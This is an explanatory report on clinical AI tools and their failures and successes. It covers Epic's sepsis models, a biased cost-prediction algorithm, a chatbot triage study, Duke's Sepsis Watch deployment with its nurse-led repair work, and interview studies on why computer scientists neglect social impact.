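Other outside tests of the same model produced areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). A hospital that relied on a validation done elsewhere could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would perform on its own patients.

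Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, addresses the earlier methodological faults, and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, including Michigan.

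| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at all four sites, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with roughly 21 to 35 alerts for every case that would develop in the next 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced some of the alerts.

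The four sites also differed in ways that a single accuracy figure could not show. Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory, in Atlanta, had to set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more patients. The model also gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count. At Michigan this left 30% of sepsis cases without a reliable score before sepsis began, compared with 10% at Emory. The speed of blood tests depends partly on staffing and laboratory access, so a hospital might improve the model's results more by changing its blood-test routine than by changing the software.

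By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Publishing a product's fault, and even correcting it in a new version, does not stop organisations from using the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether either version saved lives.

### An algorithm that measured need by cost

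Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped choose these patients. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high medical need.

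The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with how ill patients actually were, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

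The algorithm predicted costs well, with about equal accuracy for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same illnesses. Ill people can have low costs because they have trouble reaching a doctor or receive less treatment once they get there. A model that predicts spending will reproduce that pattern.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The researchers and the developer then worked on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. This experiment used the developer's data and did not measure whether more patients received help. In 2021 several of the same researchers published a guide, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, to help organisations look for similar mistakes in their algorithms.

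### Chatbots in the hands of the public

In the most recent of the four cases, the users were members of the public rather than hospital staff. Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what the person in the scenario should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

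The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases. They chose the right course of action less than 45% of the time, though the models alone did so only about 56% of the time. The control group did just as well as the people using the models at choosing a course of action, and better at naming the condition. *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, in Science News, attributed the poor results to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots.

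That is only part of the explanation, because both the volunteers and the models contributed to the failed conversations. Some volunteers left out important symptoms, and others received the right suggestion among several but did not pick it out. The models were also sensitive to small differences in wording. When two volunteers described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. When the researchers replaced the volunteers with patients simulated by another language model, the simulated patients did better, so this cheaper test would have missed much of the problem.

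Random assignment gives this study the strongest design of the four, though the volunteers were acting out scenarios rather than worrying about their own symptoms. The results are also dated, because all three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) came out in 2024 and their successors are much more capable. A newer model might ask about symptoms a person forgot to mention. Only another test with real people could show whether it does so well enough, since the older models' high scores when tested alone did not predict the problems that arose when people used them.

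### Misunderstanding, rigidity and improvisation

One explanation for failures like these is that developers build tools for a simpler world than the one their users live in. Reinmund and colleagues call this "the problem of social understanding" and trace it to computer science education, which teaches people to work with simplified abstractions. Forsythe made a similar criticism of the builders of expert systems. The explanation also fits the cost algorithm well, because its developers treated spending as a neutral measure of need when it also reflected unequal access to care.

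But a developer who chooses such a measure is not necessarily naive. Cost data are plentiful and easy to compare, and an organisation that pays for care has reason to want to know which patients will be expensive. Reinmund and colleagues observe that managers who work far from patients sometimes set the model's target early, with long-term savings in mind. Teaching developers about inequality would not help much then, because the managers make the decision.

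Mark Ackerman, who studies how people work together through computers, gave designers more credit. In 2000 he described a "social-technical gap" between what social life requires of a system and what technology can provide. In his view, designers may understand that human behaviour is flexible and ambiguous, but their technology is too rigid to cope with it. The eye-screening software, for example, applied one standard of image quality everywhere, whereas an experienced clinician can make allowances for a dark corner in a photograph, perhaps because she knows the camera and the room. Google's researchers could see the problem but had no simple fix, since a looser standard would risk wrong diagnoses.

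The chatbot study is harder to fit into Ackerman's account. A language model accepts almost any wording and can answer almost any question, which makes it far more flexible than the systems he had in mind, yet people still did badly with it. Perhaps the gap now lies in asking for missing information. A doctor who hears half a story usually asks for the rest, while a model can accept the half story and answer anyway. If so, the gap is a shortcoming of particular models and not a permanent limit of the technology.

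In both explanations, the problem lies in the design. Reinmund and colleagues add that staff adapt tools in ways nobody planned. People in the falls programme did this when they tried to turn risk factors into a list of services, and so did the Thai nurses who retook or edited photographs so that the software would accept them. Adaptation can also protect patients, for example when a nurse relies on bedside observations that the model lacks. But adaptation explains little about the Epic model or the cost algorithm, because their main faults were present before any nurse or doctor saw a score.

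Reinmund and colleagues combine all three ideas in one account, which they describe as provisional. It covers more cases than any one of the ideas alone. But because it allows for failures caused by design decisions, technical limits or users' behaviour, it can describe almost any failure afterwards without helping a hospital predict which one to expect.

### Was it simply poor machine learning?

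Many technical researchers would explain this more simply, by saying that the developers did not follow good practice in their own field. They should have used representative data, predicted the right thing and tested the model somewhere new. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) drew this lesson from the Epic case in their commentary *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short: The Importance of External Validation*. If this explanation holds generally, clinical AI needs better engineers and does not especially need social science. The four cases support it to different degrees.

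| Case | Would better data have caught the fault? | Would a better target? | Would external validation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye screening | Partly, by including poor photographs | No | Partly, if the test counted rejected images |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Partly, by leaving out signs that staff already suspected sepsis | Yes | Yes |
| Cost as a measure of need | No, if the model still predicted cost | Yes | No, if the test also used cost |
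| Chatbots for the public | Perhaps, with more conversations between real patients and chatbots | No | No, unless real people took part |

The Epic model is the clearest case for the engineers' explanation. Researchers in medicine and health data used hospital records and ordinary statistics to find the fault, and Epic's second version improved on the first after the company changed the method. Singh needed to know how hospitals bill for sepsis and when doctors order antibiotics, but people who work in hospitals can supply that knowledge.

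In the Thai case, Google's researchers had already done a large external validation. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the algorithm on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of them were "gradable", meaning clear enough to read, so the test could not show how often the tool would reject an image in a clinic. A better validation would have included unreadable images and counted the rejections, but someone still had to visit the clinics to learn that a rejection could make a patient miss a day's work, and that nurses wanted evidence to show to doctors. A user experience researcher led that work, which suggests that visiting the clinics mattered more than having a degree in anthropology.

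The engineers' explanation does not fully account for the cost algorithm's failure. Choosing a good target is part of machine learning, but no routine check would have shown that this target was bad. The model could have passed external validation in every hospital in the country, because each test would have compared predicted costs with actual costs. To find the fault, someone had to suspect that equal spending did not mean equal need, which is a fact about society. The people who found it included physicians and an economist. Their work counts as social science only on a broad definition, and it relied on statistics instead of fieldwork. The case is therefore better evidence of the need for social knowledge than of the need for ethnography.

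The engineers' explanation fits the chatbot study least well. The models' medical knowledge was sound, and a longer exam would only have confirmed that. The problem appeared when people used the models, so finding it required an experiment with human participants. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers routinely run such experiments, and a machine learning team could learn to run them too.

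If good practice means sound data and a test at another hospital, the engineers' explanation accounts fully for one of the four cases and partly for two others. Engineers can broaden good practice to include questioning the target, testing on bad photographs, watching nurses and recruiting members of the public, but their explanation then differs from the sociotechnical view only on who should do this work. The four cases are famous ones, though, not a representative sample. Sepsis models that fail for statistical reasons at a single hospital rarely become famous, so ordinary technical mistakes may well cause a larger share of disappointments overall than they do in these four cases.

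## What does a sociotechnical approach ask of developers?

A team at Duke University Hospital set out to do much of the work that Google and Epic had not done at first. Its tool, Sepsis Watch, estimates which emergency department patients are about to develop sepsis, and the hospital began using it in November 2018. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch as a sociotechnical system, not just a model.

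Most of the published accounts come from people close to the project. Sendak and colleagues built the tool. For their study, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish did 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and more than 30 hours of observation. Outside foundations paid for her research, but she also co-wrote the paper. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) is based on interviews with seven emergency physicians and eight nurses, four of whom had helped to develop the tool. Five of that paper's authors are named inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to a company in which they hold no shares. These sources are good evidence of what the team did, but weaker evidence of how well it worked. The physicians' complaints in Sandhu's paper are easier to believe than the praise, because the project had no reason to exaggerate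 complaints.

### The problem and the definition

Front-line clinicians proposed the project in October 2015, and work began the following April. When Duke's in-house innovation group chooses proposals, it weighs the importance of the problem and the room for improvement more than the novelty of the technology. Sepsis was a good candidate because the hospital's performance was poor and federal officials were preparing to publish each hospital's results on a measure called SEP-1. The measure checks whether staff complete a "bundle" of tests and treatments within three and six hours.

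An earlier alert system at Duke had failed. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The clinicians on the new project also thought that their colleagues usually noticed sepsis but did not follow it up, and one physician urged the team to "think beyond detection". *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, reports figures that fit this view. Among 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department over six months before the launch, staff took blood cultures within three hours from 90% but gave antibiotics on time to only 62%. They completed cultures, antibiotics and a lactate test on time for 51%. The team therefore designed most of the software to track treatment, whereas developers who had started from a prediction model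 might well have built only the alarm.

But clinicians did not all see the same problem. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, reports that some Duke doctors did not believe the hospital had a problem with sepsis deaths, because they were busy with broken bones and severe mental illness. An emergency physician doubted the tool for nearly the opposite reason, telling Sandhu that the department thought about sepsis all the time and did not need reminding. In both accounts, the physicians who would receive the warnings did not much want them. Developers cannot simply take their problem from "clinicians" if the ones who propose it are not the ones whose work will change.

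The team then had to decide what the model should predict. Doctors have no universally accepted definition of sepsis, and experts who review the same cases often disagree. Clinicians from several specialties agreed on criteria, in line with SEP-1, that a computer could check against hospital records, and they chose the threshold and time window for each measurement. This avoided Epic's early mistake of relying on billing codes. Every accuracy figure for Sepsis Watch therefore measures how well the model predicts sepsis as Duke defined it, and a hospital that preferred another definition would have to recalculate those figures.

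### The model

The team trained the model on about 42,000 hospital stays. The software combines fixed facts about a patient, such as age and earlier illnesses, with changing ones, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs. Staff take these measurements at irregular times, so the original design used a statistical method called a Gaussian process to estimate how each one changed between readings. Every hour, a recurrent neural network, a type of model suited to sequences, used the patient's history to estimate the probability that the patient would meet the sepsis criteria within the next four hours. A separate program checked every five minutes whether the patient already met the criteria. The team dropped the Gaussian process for the launch, which saved engineering work and reduced accuracy only slightly.

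The model's area under the curve was 0.88 on older records that the team had set aside and 0.94 on emergency visits to the same hospital in 2018. The software marked a patient as high risk when the probability of sepsis passed 60%. At that threshold the positive predictive value was 20%, so about four in five of these warnings were wrong. The team made staffing part of the model's specification by considering how many warnings one nurse could handle when it set the threshold, and it settled on a maximum of four an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another seven were at high risk.

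Like Epic's model, the Sepsis Watch model uses signs that staff already suspect an infection, such as an order for antibiotics, because these improved its predictions. An emergency physician told Sandhu that a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour after every order for blood cultures. Such a call adds nothing to the diagnosis, though it may prompt the physician to complete the treatment. Even after two years of consultation with clinicians, the model sometimes flagged cases that physicians already suspected.

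### The nurse and the telephone

After the failure of the pop-ups, clinicians proposed that a person should screen the warnings. They chose the rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. The procedure had five steps:

1. A nurse watches a tablet that shows every patient in the emergency department on a coloured card: black for those who meet the sepsis criteria, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low.
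2. The nurse telephones the senior emergency physician about each patient with a black or red card.
3. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. The nurse may not make the diagnosis.
4. If the physician agrees, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list and tracks the three-hour and six-hour items.
5. If an item is outstanding, the nurse contacts the emergency staff again.

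For three months before the launch, the software ran silently on live data. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases three days after the event to check the threshold. After the launch, a committee of nurses, physicians and administrators met every month and approved changes. At first the rapid response nurse asked the nurse in charge of admissions to pass on reminders about treatment, but going through the bedside nurse was faster, so the committee changed the rule. The nurses had started keeping notes on a paper form, and the second version of the software, in January 2019, gave them more room for comments on screen. After Sandhu's interviews, the team stopped requiring a call when a physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already begun treatment.

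### Four practices

Sendak and colleagues draw four practices from the project: defining the problem in context, building relationships, respecting professional discretion, and keeping feedback going between designers and users.

Building relationships took a surprising amount of time. In the month before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week bringing together leaders of the nurses, emergency physicians and ward doctors. The statisticians and programmers had little contact with front-line staff in those weeks, and clinicians who had helped design the tool promoted it to their colleagues.

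The Sepsis Watch team respected clinicians' discretion partly as a concession. An MIT Sloan Management Review article on 15 AI tools at Duke reports that emergency clinicians pushed back against the tool until the team left the diagnosis and the ordering of tests and drugs to them. Discretion also has a medical justification. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital that nearly led staff to give a dialysis patient intravenous fluids, which might have been unsafe, before a clinician intervened. That hospital used different software, but clinicians clearly need the authority to ignore a tool that is wrong four times in five.

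### Trust without an interpretable model

Sepsis Watch is not interpretable, meaning that clinicians cannot see why it gave a particular answer. Many researchers think clinicians will trust only interpretable models. The builders of Sepsis Watch defend their design by comparing it to a laboratory test, which most doctors use without knowing exactly how it works because they know how reliable it is. Doctors also understand the causes of sepsis poorly, and the treatment protocol is largely the same whatever the cause. The builders doubt that physicians want to shift their attention from patients to software, and they note that researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation.

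The team offered evidence instead of explanations. It compared the model with other methods on Duke's own records and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. It wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a drug label, listing the tool's purpose, accuracy and unsuitable uses. It also registered a clinical trial in advance and appointed an outside board to monitor safety. Before the launch, Elish (2018) found in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* that statistics convinced managers, whereas clinicians preferred individual cases in which they might recognise a mistake of their own.

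The results support the argument only in part. The nurses trusted the model and preferred it to earlier tools. The physicians trusted it less, and some asked the nurses how it had reached its predictions, but the nurses did not know either. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," one nurse says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Sendak and colleagues concede that a clinical decision needs a justification even if a model's output does not, and that connecting the two takes considerable work. Duke had left this work to the nurses rather than the software, and they did it by searching the patient's record for reasons.

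The argument also applies better to sepsis than to some other conditions. Elish gives the example of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. The right treatment depends on the cause, so a warning without information about the cause would be less useful.

The team also took care never to use the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications or presentations. A physician told Elish that doctors associated machine learning with a loss of autonomy. Avoiding the term may have spared the tool some unfair suspicion, but it is an odd way to earn trust in a system that doesn't show how it reaches its results. Both nurses and physicians later told Sandhu they did not know enough about machine learning to judge the model.

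### Repair work

Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call the nurses' efforts "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a report from the research institute Data & Society. A new tool breaks some of the working relations around it, and it cannot work as intended until someone mends them. According to a passage that McNealy (2020) quotes from a related essay, *Sepsis Watch in Practice*, repair is not about recovering the status quo.

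Sepsis Watch upset the usual chain of command. Physicians normally direct nurses, but now a nurse who had never seen the patient had to call a senior physician and raise a possible diagnosis. The two often did not know each other because they worked in different parts of the hospital. Hao reports that one nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" Early on, some physicians asked whether the calls had to do with a lawsuit, and worried about malpractice claims if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis.

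The nurses did most of the repair work. They began reading the patient's record before each call to show that they knew the case. They asked physicians whether it was a good time to talk, avoided calling during shift changes, and discussed several patients in one call. They also tried not to argue when a physician disagreed. Head nurses held pizza parties to win their colleagues over. The designers had not planned for the nurses to read the records, but this became essential to how the tool worked.

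Elish and Watkins argue that this everyday work of making a tool function goes unrecognised because people in AI value invention and theory, "typically elite and masculine forms of work". It may also be overlooked because unplanned work appears in no budget or job description, and nobody notices it when it succeeds.

The nurses Sandhu interviewed saw the job as more than a burden. They were proud of it, and one preferred it to lifting and cleaning on the ward because it allowed more time to think. Three of the eight had helped develop the tool, so they may have been unusually keen. Many of the physicians appreciated getting a call from a person instead of a pop-up, but one said that "every single call we get is completely disruptive".

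Repair work can also reduce a tool's value. Sandhu found that nurses sometimes waited for more test results before calling, even though the model could identify patients at risk within an hour of their arrival. Hao reports that the nurses decided to call once a day about several patients, while Sandhu describes a milder practice of grouping patients by area of the department. If the nurses did wait for one daily call, some physicians would have received a four-hour warning after the four hours had passed. Developers who rely on the goodwill of staff to handle the social side may never learn about such trade-offs.

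Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether any improvement in care came from the model, since regular calls from a nurse might have kept sepsis in physicians' minds. To find out, a hospital would have to compare Sepsis Watch with the same nurses making calls based on a simpler score.

### Demands at each stage

Sepsis Watch and Duke's other tools suggest a list of demands that covers a project from start to finish.

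1. Choose a problem that the intended users have. Leaders of Duke's intensive care unit asked for a tool to identify heart attack patients who could safely go elsewhere. Emergency clinicians had to enter extra data for the benefit of another department, and the tool had failed within three weeks. When developers planned a tool for low-risk blood clots in the lung, they asked the emergency clinicians first. They learned that the clinicians' main difficulty was arranging follow-up appointments, and worked on that too.
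2. Define the prediction target with the people who will act on it. They need to know what the target leaves out, as hospitals did not when they treated cost as a measure of illness, and the prediction has to come early enough to be useful.
3. Design the workflow along with the model. The team has to decide who receives the output, whom that person tells and who can overrule it.
4. Provide staff for the new work. For a tool that detects kidney disease, Duke created a clinical post to monitor more than 50,000 patients and check each warning before it reached their doctor.
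5. Test the tool on local patients, first silently and then in use. One of the leaders of Sepsis Watch told Elish that even a move to other wards at Duke would require new validation.
6. Monitor the data and the staff. Sendak and colleagues suspect that clinicians relied on the model too much at first. The tool also changes the records it learns from. If a warning leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, a later version could take the warning for a mistake.
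7. Agree in advance on when to withdraw the tool. The Sepsis Watch team set targets and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. The Model Facts sheet also advises hospitals to stop using the model if staff raise concerns or its performance deteriorates.

A hospital can probably withdraw a tool more easily when the contract for it comes up for renewal. Campbell (2021) describes a hospital unit whose administrators decided not to renew their contract for the Rothman Index, a commercial system that predicts when patients will deteriorate. A tool that a hospital built itself has no renewal date, and its makers may be reluctant to give it up.

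Developers cannot meet all these demands alone, because only managers can create a nursing post or change how they assess their staff. Managers at Duke did both, and began to assess emergency clinicians partly on how well they identified low-risk lung clots. The makers of Sepsis Watch worked for the hospital and could arrange a meeting with its chief nursing officer. A company that sells software to hundreds of hospitals cannot do that at each one, but it can at least tell buyers how many staff the tool requires and what those staff will have to do.

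### What NASSS and a checklist add

The Duke list covers what happens inside one hospital. In 2017 Greenhalgh and colleagues published a broader framework, NASSS (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability), to explain why health organisations reject some technologies, abandon others, or fail to extend a successful trial. They combined 28 earlier frameworks with case studies and arrived at seven dimensions. Sepsis Watch can illustrate each of them.

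| Dimension | Example from Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|
| The condition | Doctors had no agreed definition of sepsis |
| The technology | The hospital's record system could not run the model |
| The value | Managers wanted better sepsis care, but some physicians saw little use for the tool |
| The adopters | Nurses had to telephone senior physicians they did not know |
| The organisation | Senior leaders supported the project |
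| The wider system | Federal reporting made poor sepsis care more visible |
| Adaptation over time | The team changed the screen and the workflow within months |

The wider system is the main addition to the Duke list. Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems*, used NASSS to study a large hospital in Quebec with 87 AI projects. In 2021, only four were part of routine services, and about 82 were still in development or early use. Many of the projects were still young, so four out of 87 is not a success rate. The researchers interviewed 29 people, including managers, clinicians, patients and suppliers. Some of the obstacles were outside the hospital's control, such as the lack of official rules on reimbursement and insurance, and investors whose priorities differed from the hospital's needs.

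NASSS also treats the introduction of a technology as unpredictable, so a plan made at the start will not be enough. The framework is meant to stimulate discussion and gives no score or order of priority, so a small team might struggle to decide which of the seven dimensions to work on first.

Checklists are easier to use. *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings* (Owoyemi, Osuchukwu and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 35 questions on planning, design and development, and implementation, which developers answer "yes", "no" or "partially done". The questions cover several things a technical team could easily forget, such as an economic analysis, a simulation with users in realistic conditions, and a plan for changes in the data over time.

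The researchers drew up 45 questions from 20 published studies and an earlier study of their own, and asked a panel of health and technology professionals to rate them. The panel found nearly all the questions relevant, but some members said the list was too long. "I would cut the questions in half," one wrote, and another warned that people gloss over long checklists. A third wanted to know whether a team had completed a policy rather than just thought about one. The researchers cut the list to 34 questions and later added one.

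The panel's agreement is evidence that professionals consider the questions relevant, but not that teams who use the checklist build better tools. The list is also not fully independent of Duke's experience, because one of the 20 studies was the Sepsis Watch implementation paper. The Duke case helps to reveal two weaknesses in the list. None of the questions covers when to withdraw a tool, and developers have to say whether they have "identified and addressed" resistance, which suggests that resistance is an obstacle to remove. But at Duke, the emergency physicians who objected to redundant calls were right, and the team changed the procedure.

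### The cost, and the next hospital

Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly what four people work in a year, not counting the many students and trainee doctors who contributed. An earlier project to introduce a simpler statistical model took far less effort and cost about $220,000. The team spent six months in weekly calls with the supplier of the hospital's record system before concluding that the model needed more computing power than that system could provide. The hospital then paid for a separate connection. It also created a full-time post to work with front-line staff and needed a nurse to watch the screen on every shift.

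Some of this was a one-off investment. Duke now uses the same infrastructure for other models, and senior leaders approved five more machine learning projects in the following round. But Duke had its own data scientists, programmers and clinical researchers, and its health system paid for the development. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals without such staff may face higher costs.

In June 2019 Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of two community hospitals in the same health system. This was easier than moving it to an unrelated hospital would have been, but team members still expected that staff there would want different evidence and that Duke's reputation would affect how much they trusted the tool. Elish told Hao that developing the tool for one particular department had been key to its success, and that the challenge was to keep this local fit at a larger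 scale.

Wiesenfeld, Aphinyanaphongs and Nov (2022), in *AI model transferability in healthcare*, explain why it is difficult to transfer a model from one hospital to another. They spent three years studying prediction models in a system of several hospitals, and concentrate on differences in the work around a model. Their own hospital system had a model that identified patients likely to deteriorate from Covid-19, and put it in the hands of a team of nurses who already visited patients at risk. A hospital without such a team would have to give the work to someone else. Clinicians who champion a tool are also hard to replace, because their influence depends on colleagues who know them.

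The financial case can change as well. Two radiologists read each breast scan in Britain, but usually only one does in the United States, so software that replaces a second reader could save money only in Britain. A hospital that already treats sepsis well has less to gain from a sepsis tool.

Wiesenfeld and colleagues propose that developers send the software with a fact sheet like Duke's, training materials, the route each warning should take, the costs, and the original hospital's rate of sepsis. The package would describe jobs by function, for example "the person who checks each warning", because another hospital may have no rapid response nurse. Local clinicians would then adapt the workflow. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a short commentary that did not test the package in a trial. What Duke's nurses learned about when to telephone would also be harder to pass on than the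 route of the call.

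## Why do many computer scientists leave social impact aside?

Much of the work on Sepsis Watch concerned phone calls, staffing and professional pride rather than software. Critics often call computer scientists who leave such matters aside "resistant", a word that covers at least four kinds of behaviour. The table shows what the developer of an invented sepsis alert might say in each case.

| Behaviour | What the developer might say |
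|---|---|
| Rejecting the responsibility | "What nurses do with the alert is not a question for computer science." |
| Postponing | "It matters, and I'll look into it once the model is accurate enough." |
| Passing it on | "It matters, but the hospital's managers should deal with it." |
| Borrowing social methods without the training | "I'll write a questionnaire for the nurses myself." |

A developer who postpones considering social impact may only need time and a deadline, but one who rejects responsibility for it needs a reason to accept it. The developer with the questionnaire is engaging with social questions but avoiding social scientists.

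Two interview studies give the most detail. In *That's important, but...* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American research universities, from doctoral students to full professors. They asked about "unintended consequences", meaning effects on society that the researchers had not aimed for, even if they could have foreseen them. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies who also publish academic papers. Two of them had since moved to universities.

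### What researchers do about social impact

Hardly anyone in these interviews rejected the responsibility outright. None of the 20 university researchers admitted to ignoring social consequences altogether, but several knew colleagues who did. One described machine learning researchers who had decided to work on algorithms "and not worry about social issues". This view is probably more common than it appears from the interviews, because people may not want to admit it to an interviewer who is plainly interested in ethics. Some company researchers came close to this view by exempting their own field. One, who makes computer graphics run faster, saw no need to think about society because other researchers, not customers, use the results.

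Researchers much more often put off thinking about social impact. All 20 university researchers told Do and colleagues that considering unintended consequences was important, and 18 remembered a project of their own that had produced some. Yet none looked for such consequences as a regular part of their research. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none. Most reacted after something had happened. One released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it misbehave, and the researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter.

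Researchers also passed the responsibility to many other people. Five of the company researchers said explicitly that it lay mainly with the product teams that turn research into something customers use. Several university researchers relied on the ethics committee that approves studies with human participants. But under US rules, these committees must protect the participants and not consider how the findings might later affect society. In some laboratories, students and professors could be relying on each other, since some doctoral students assumed their supervisors would spot any problem, and some professors thought students were well prepared because most now take an ethics course.

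Some researchers also set social impact aside because they meant well. One told Do and colleagues that it made little sense to worry about negative consequences, because the research was meant to reduce an existing problem. Developers of medical software could easily think the same way, and the hospitals that used predicted cost as a measure of need were also trying to help.

The interviews offer less evidence about borrowed methods, which Forsythe had complained about in the 1990s, because neither team set out to study them. But all but two of the 25 company researchers confused protecting a study's participants with considering the study's later effects on society, a mistake that might affect work using those methods. A psychologist, for example, answered a question about social impact by describing how the team had protected participants' privacy. Researchers in sociology and responsible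 AI made the same mistake, so training in social science does not reliably prevent it.

AI research on social questions has also become less interdisciplinary, according to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025). This is consistent with computer scientists studying social topics without social scientists, but it does not show that they do so badly.

### Careers, speed and what counts as success

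Deng and colleagues describe four factors that influence company researchers: their relationship with product teams, a culture that puts innovation and speed first, misconceptions about social impact, and a lack of organised support. For university researchers, Do and colleagues name two main barriers: the lack of a method and academic habits that reward rapid progress and publication. Speed and rewards appear in both studies, although the rewards differ.

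University researchers need to publish papers, and one interviewee thought that most reviewers did not seriously consider social impact when deciding whether to accept a paper. If so, spending time on another experiment helps a researcher's career more than spending it on possible harms. Several participants also saw the impact statement, a passage on social consequences that some conferences require, as a formality. Sixteen of the 25 company researchers said they began to think about theirs only when the deadline was close.

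Companies and universities also define success differently. A researcher who had worked in both told Deng and colleagues that academics mostly measured impact by new ideas, conference acceptances, grants and citations, whereas colleagues at a company were most excited when an idea reached users. Neither measure accounts for harm. Some funders ask applicants about a project's effects on society, but one university researcher told Do and colleagues that applicants usually describe these effects positively to win the money.

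In companies, the pressure comes from managers and colleagues. A junior researcher working on software that swaps faces in images worried that people under 18 might misuse it, but kept quiet to avoid being "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited about the project. Another said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising possible harms with their managers. One team had built an image system that assumed everyone was either male or female and wanted to deal with that before releasing it, but the product manager pressed for speed.

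These people had seen a problem and felt unable to act on it. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, found the same among software engineers more generally. They surveyed 115 engineers about ethical concerns with software they had worked on, and interviewed 21 of them. Many had concerns, but fear for their income or immigration status, workplace culture and their employer's incentives limited what they could do. Small faults were easier to raise than large ones. When one engineer reported an error in safety software for construction cranes, the company investigated at once. Another, at a firm that made payday loans, objected to the business itself and concluded, "It's not really a concern you can raise."

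The survey by Widder and colleagues shows that some engineers who appear indifferent may have decided that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Teaching these engineers to recognise harms would change little, because they already recognise them. The survey recruited engineers who had concerns, so it cannot show how common concerns are among engineers.

In all the interviews, people may also have overstated the role of incentives, because it is usually more comfortable to blame an employer or the publication system than to admit that a subject is boring. Forsythe's warning against taking people's accounts of their own behaviour at face value applies here too. The stories about particular incidents are more convincing than the general complaints because they include details that a person would have little reason to invent.

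### When the work comes in separate parts

Most AI products involve more than one team. One company might train a general image model, a second might adapt it to chest X-rays, and a third might build it into a hospital's record system. The hospital then decides which patients to use it on. Each group can regard harm to patients as someone else's concern.

Widder and Nafus found this pattern in a 2023 interview study with engineers. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they found that people accept responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of research on accountability for AI, describes a similar effect inside a single organisation. When several teams or levels of management share responsibility, it can be impossible to say who should answer for a bad result.

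One company researcher, who works on making mobile apps accessible to disabled people, said that non-disclosure agreements between teams in the same company could keep researchers from knowing whether a product would use their work. Another said that product teams could do whatever they liked with the results, and that "you basically lose control". These researchers are passing on responsibility for social impact, but they also lack some of the information they would need to exercise it.

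Deng and colleagues found some evidence that researchers pay more attention to social impact when they work closer to the product. One participant's team had regarded its work as largely theoretical, and began to ask what could go wrong only when the company put its machine learning systems into products. Several participants who had little contact with product teams rarely assessed social impact and thought it unnecessary. But even the researchers who did consider harm often thought only about existing customers and neglected other people the product might affect, which in medicine would be like considering the hospital that buys a tool but not the patients.

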